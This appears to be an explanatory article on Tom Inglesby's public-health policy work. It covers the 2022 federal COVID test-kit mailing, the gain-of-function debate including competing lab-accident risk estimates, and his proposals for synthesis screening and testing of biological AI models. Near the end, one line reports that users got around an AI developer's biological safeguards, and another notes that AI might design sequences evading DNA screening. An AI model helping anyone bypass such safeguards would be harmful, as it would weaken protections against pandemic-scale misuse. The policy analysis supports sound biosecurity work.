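The Postal Service built its ordering website and packing operation in three weeks. The site took more than 54 million orders in its first two days and handled 10 million an hour at its busiest, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19 Test Kit Distribution* (2022). By July 31 the Postal Service had delivered over 145 million kits of four tests each.

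Delivery was slower than officials suggested. On February 16 Jeff Zients, the White House COVID-19 coordinator, said that 90 percent of packages arrived within 48 hours, counting from when they shipped, but most of the wait came before shipping. The White House had said tests would usually ship within 7 to 12 days of an order. Four weeks after the site opened, the Postal Service had shipped 50 million orders, so at least 4 million orders from the first two days still had not shipped.

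By then reported cases had fallen to an average of 147,000 a day, about a fifth of the January 12 figure. The busiest delivery day was even later, on February 22, with over 6 million packages, according to Tallahatchie News' *USPS has delivered over 270M COVID test kits*. Most households therefore received their first kits after the Omicron peak, though they could keep them for later.

Luisi and colleagues surveyed 3,400 adults in April and May 2022. They estimated that 94 percent of households knew about the program, 60 percent had ordered kits and 32 percent had used at least one test. The ordering figure is weak independent evidence because the researchers adjusted their results to fit the White House's count of 70 million orders, but their findings on who used the tests are more informative.

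Among people who had tested in the previous six months, 42 percent of Black respondents and 35 percent of white respondents had used a government kit. For other home tests, such as those from pharmacies, the figures were 12 percent and 46 percent. Free delivery removed the wide racial gap seen with these other tests. Older people, who were most likely to die of COVID-19, used the government kits less. In households that had ordered kits, 27 percent of adults aged 65 and over had used one, compared with 55 percent of those under 35.

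About 24 percent of users, or nearly 14 million people, said they would have been unlikely to test without the program. This is probably the best available estimate of how much extra testing the program produced. Most other users would have tested anyway, though many would have paid for it. The survey did not record the result of each test, so it cannot show how many infections the kits detected, let alone prevented.

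The inspector general's auditors found that the Postal Service had properly accounted for the $1.035 billion HHS paid it in advance, although some early cost estimates lacked enough support. They also found that managers had skipped some of their own software procedures to finish the website on time. The audit did not cover the processing of the kits, where most of the delay occurred.

### Late orders and lost funding

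On January 11, the day before Inglesby's appointment, senators told federal health officials that they had wasted months of possible test production during the mid-2021 lull, The Washington Times (2022) reported. A group of Democratic senators had also sent the administration pointed questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about test shortages since September 2020, according to the Press Herald.

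Inglesby gave two main answers that week. He told PBS that supply had grown more than tenfold since August, that more companies were entering the market, and that "we would like to go faster". When NPR's host recalled people handing out free packs of tests on British street corners in November, Inglesby replied that every country was struggling to meet demand during Omicron. That was a fair description of January, but it did not explain why Britain had been giving tests away two months earlier, when Americans were still paying for theirs.

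The administration's own figures support the senators. After it committed $3 billion in the autumn, the monthly supply of tests grew from 46 million in October to over 300 million in December. The same commitment in June would probably have stocked store shelves before Thanksgiving. The previous winter had brought a large wave and another was likely, even though nobody could have predicted Omicron in June. Biden did not announce the household order until December, and on January 11 Inglesby said officials were just closing the contracts.

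The best defense of the delay in ordering tests is that money was only part of the problem. Two major manufacturers received FDA authorization only in the last week of December, so the government could not have bought their tests earlier. But the government could have acted sooner on authorization too. The program that sped up those two authorizations began only in October.

Inglesby's February request to manufacturers was meant to prevent the same thing from happening after Omicron, but it depended on money that the administration did not get. On January 12 Zients had said that "we have the money that we need to fight Omicron" and that the White House would ask for more if necessary. By March 17, when cases were much lower, Biden (2022) was warning in *Statement by President Joe Biden on the White House COVID-19 Response Coordinator* that time was running out for Congress to pay for tests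 and treatments. Congress provided no new COVID-19 money that year. It might have refused in January too, but the administration would have had a stronger case while people were lining up for tests.

As a result, the federal program that paid for uninsured people's tests stopped accepting claims in late March, and the government suspended orders for free kits from September 2 until December 19. Manufacturers again had few federal orders to sustain them when demand was low, which was the problem Inglesby had asked them to help solve.

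He served on a temporary White House team, and no permanent body took over its work. GAO recommended a national testing strategy in January 2021, but its *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) found that HHS still had no such strategy and no standing forum where agencies, laboratories and manufacturers could plan together for the next epidemic.

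## Proposing rules for high-risk biology and AI

Most of Inglesby's policy work concerns how to respond to epidemics, but since 2011 he has also proposed rules to keep researchers, and more recently AI developers, from causing one. Nearly all infectious-disease research carries little or no risk of starting an epidemic, and much of it leads to vaccines and medicines. The rules need to cover the few projects that could kill millions of people without stopping this useful work. Regulators also have to decide whether to allow an experiment before anyone knows how dangerous the result will be.

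### Engineered influenza

In 2011 news spread that two teams had altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it passed easily between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam led one team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed close to 60 percent of those with confirmed infections.

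That December, Inglesby, Cicero and Henderson (2011) published *The Risk of Engineering a Highly Transmissible H5N1 Virus* in the Center's journal. In a column, *Benefits of H5N1 research do not outweigh the risks*, the three asked whether scientists should engineer H5N1 strains to spread easily among people and answered, "In our view, no." Inglesby (2012) made the case alone the next month in *Engineered H5N1*, published in a medical journal. He wrote that seasonal flu infects up to a fifth of the world's population each year but kills only a small fraction of those infected, and he feared a virus that combined the reach of seasonal flu with the lethality of H5N1.

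The government did not stop the work until October 2014. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that earlier that year federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The White House then paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, here meaning those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

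Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby 2014), written with Marc Lipsitch, then a Harvard epidemiologist. They complained that "gain of function" was too broad a term, since it also covers harmless laboratory techniques, and wanted to restrict only the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had more than 250 active projects on influenza and coronaviruses, of which the pause affected 18.

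Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that reviewers should compare these experiments with other uses of the same money. Any research may bring unexpected benefits, they said, so that possibility is no reason to prefer dangerous research. Supporters said the ferret experiments helped health agencies recognize threatening strains in nature. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic, so nobody could show that the predictions worked.

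### The 2014 estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted numbers instead of assurances that laboratories were safe. Their sample calculation multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection then spreads out of control, and the number of people the pandemic would kill.

They estimated the chance of infection from records of biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest grade of containment. American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated microbes had reported four infections at that level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The true rate for level 3 was probably higher, because the government published no separate count and the 2,044 included laboratories of other grades. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1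 percent per full-time worker per year.

A computer simulation suggested a 10 to 20 percent chance of spread, and simpler models gave estimates from 5 to 60 percent. With the wider range, the chance of starting a pandemic is 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year. The simulation's range alone would give 0.02 to 0.04 percent per laboratory-year, or one pandemic in every 2,500 to 5,000 laboratory-years.

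The article estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. It assumed that 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people would be infected and that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. Both estimates are too low, since these assumptions give a range of about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

The last step multiplies the deaths by the probability. The article gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, but its assumptions give about 1,700 to 1.6 million. Per worker-year, it gave 10,000 to more than 10 million, but the assumptions give about 8,400 to 9.6 million. Correcting the arithmetic hardly changes the conclusion. An expected toll is an average, and in almost every year nobody would die. The range is nearly a thousandfold, mostly because nobody knows how lethal an engineered strain would be in people.

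Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their figures might be too high because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, workers may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

#### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier based his reply on those points. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) calculated that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

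He noted that none of the reported American infections involved a virus, and that about 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories. That gave him a starting rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by a further 80 percent for antiviral drugs. He then divided the 5 to 60 percent chance of spread by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would be in quarantine, and by two because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

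| Per worker per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | About 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Chance of both | 0.05 to 0.6 percent | At most 3 in a trillion |

The results differ by a factor of about two billion. The choice of accident records accounts for a factor of 700, the protections against infection for about 140, and the assumptions about spread for 20,000.

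Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed all three in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories. Having no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also statistically consistent with a true rate of up to three in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is close to their own figure. They called Fouchier's tenfold reduction for precautions and hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary. They said drugs and vaccines together would probably cut a worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. Klotz (2015) also thought Fouchier's accident rate was too low.

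Their best argument was that some accidents bypass every precaution at once. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated laboratory workers don't protect the people who receive such material. Fouchier's method multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if each worked independently of the others, so its estimate of the risk is far too low. Fouchier was right, however, that figures from ordinary laboratories probably overstate the danger in his.

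The government commissioned its own assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. That is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate once several laboratories are counted, but vastly above Fouchier's. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of the company's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for basic research on laboratory accidents.

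Small yearly risks add up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories doing this kind of flu research in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1 to 13 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

### US policy from 2014 to 2026

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. It issued a broader policy in 2024. President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025 and ordered a replacement policy, which the White House completed in July 2026.

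The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could do serious harm to society and are likely to produce any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A single independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the board are in place.

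The new policy does some of what Inglesby had asked for. In 2018 he told the Senate that agencies should disclose what they approved and why, and the policy requires the board to report publicly each year on its recommendations. But it uses the term he and Lipsitch had called misleading, and it is much broader than the pause he supported in 2014, since its seven outcomes cover plant and animal diseases as well as human pandemics.

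Reactions were divided. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the banned categories were so broad that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that were "too permissive" or "too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Inglesby's Center whose views are not necessarily his, believed the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

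The ban does not cover purely computational work, including AI models that design new microbes, unless the work involves a country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. The ban does apply once a researcher plans to make a microbe designed this way. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted.

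### Three requests about AI

Inglesby had asked for more than monitoring when he testified to a Senate health subcommittee in November 2023, nine days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In his statement, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby (2023) ranked two dangers above the rest. AI might make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and it might help someone create an entirely new biological agent that could start a pandemic. He was concerned about both general-purpose chatbots and AI models trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. He said the evidence was preliminary, but that early studies he had been briefed on were "quite worrying".

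He praised Biden's order and asked Congress to go further in three ways:

1. Give HHS the power to make every buyer of synthetic DNA or RNA use a supplier that screens orders and customers.
2. Commission a rapid report on whether the order was enough to prevent the worst biological risks.
3. Require developers of models with serious dual-use risks to test them, and have a federal agency audit the models and recommend what powers it would need if one failed.

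Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

#### Synthesis screening

Synthesis screening has been the most successful of the three. A supplier checks whether an ordered sequence resembles part of a dangerous microbe and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Inglesby valued this because a digital design cannot infect anyone until someone physically makes it.

Biden's order applied only to buyers with federal research money. Inglesby believed that the president had no authority over anyone else, so he turned to Congress. He cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans favored extending the rule to all buyers and 12 percent opposed it. He also wanted an international agreement, pointing out that about 60 percent of the gene synthesis market was outside North America.

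Screening continued after the order that had required it ended. In May 2025 Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the Biden-era rules, and the new policy appeared on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. Recipients of federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines for making them, from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Private buyers are still exempt, so the gap that Inglesby described in 2023 remains. Earlier in 2026 a group of scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies asked Congress in a letter to make screening mandatory.

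AI could also weaken the screening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will write the new technical standards, has warned that AI might design dangerous sequences that current software does not recognize. Microsoft researchers demonstrated the problem in October 2025 and helped suppliers improve their software. This makes checking customers more important, since that doesn't depend on recognizing the sequence.

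#### The rapid report and model testing

Inglesby had wanted the rapid report because the studies Biden ordered would not go to Congress, propose laws or concentrate on the gravest risks. When Trump revoked the order, the report no longer had a subject. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published one of the studies Inglesby had considered insufficient, on AI and weapons of mass destruction. A Senate bill, S. 4363, would have the next federal biodefense assessment cover engineered biology. The new interagency monitoring group is the closest thing now in place to the report he wanted.

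Congress has not required model testing either. Biden's order had required companies to report the results of any safety tests on their most powerful models, but not to run them. Inglesby asked what the government could do if a test showed that a model was too dangerous to release. He suggested that an agency might need the power to pause or end the model's development. He was most worried about models that developers publish for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

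According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal law gives an agency broad power over AI, and companies largely set their own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing biological and other risks. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to an agency. This proposal is close to what Inglesby had requested.

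### Choosing which models to test

In papers published after the hearing, Inglesby and his co-authors tried to define which models a testing law should cover. *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, which he and Cicero co-wrote with others, appeared in *Science* in August 2024. It argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments should require tests before release. The requirement would apply only to biological AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive data, so most academic developers would be exempt.

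Inglesby also co-wrote a *Nature* article that November, which argued that safety tests should give priority to harms on the scale of a pandemic. The 2025 paper *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* developed this further. To decide which abilities evaluators should look for in a model, Inglesby and his colleagues drew on decades of debate over which laboratory experiments are too dangerous. He and Lipsitch had applied the same method to pathogens in 2014, picking out the few capabilities that could cause a pandemic and leaving the rest alone.

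Computing power is a crude way to choose models, because a small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large one trained without it. In 2026 the Center published two papers on governing biological data, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* and *Risk-Based Categorization and Governance of Biological Data in AI Systems*. The Center's list names no authors, so the papers are better credited to the Center than to Inglesby. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also covers data as a separate subject, alongside general-purpose models, biological AI tools and synthesis screening.

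### What AI adds in the laboratory

Skeptics argue that governments should find out what AI enables people to do in a real laboratory before regulating models. A chatbot may answer questions correctly and still be little help to someone who has never handled living cells. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that designs from biological AI models may not work when someone makes them. Premature rules could also burden the academic groups that build many of these tools.

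Evidence from 2025 supports both sides. In April the nonprofit SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. In September researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. Those viruses cannot infect people, but the result weakens the claim that AI designs are only theoretical.

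The strongest evidence for the skeptics comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. It assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory biology tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only novices, and AI may help trained scientists more.

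Safeguards matter more if trained people gain the most from AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not allege that they meant harm.

Inglesby and the skeptics both want better measurement, which his 2023 proposal would have required of developers, but they disagree over whether the law should require tests before a model's release. Trials with real laboratory work provide better evidence, but they are slow. By the time Active Site published its results, companies had replaced the models it tested with stronger ones. That delay is a good reason to require quicker tests before developers release a model that nobody can withdraw afterward, even though such tests may overstate what its users could do in a laboratory.
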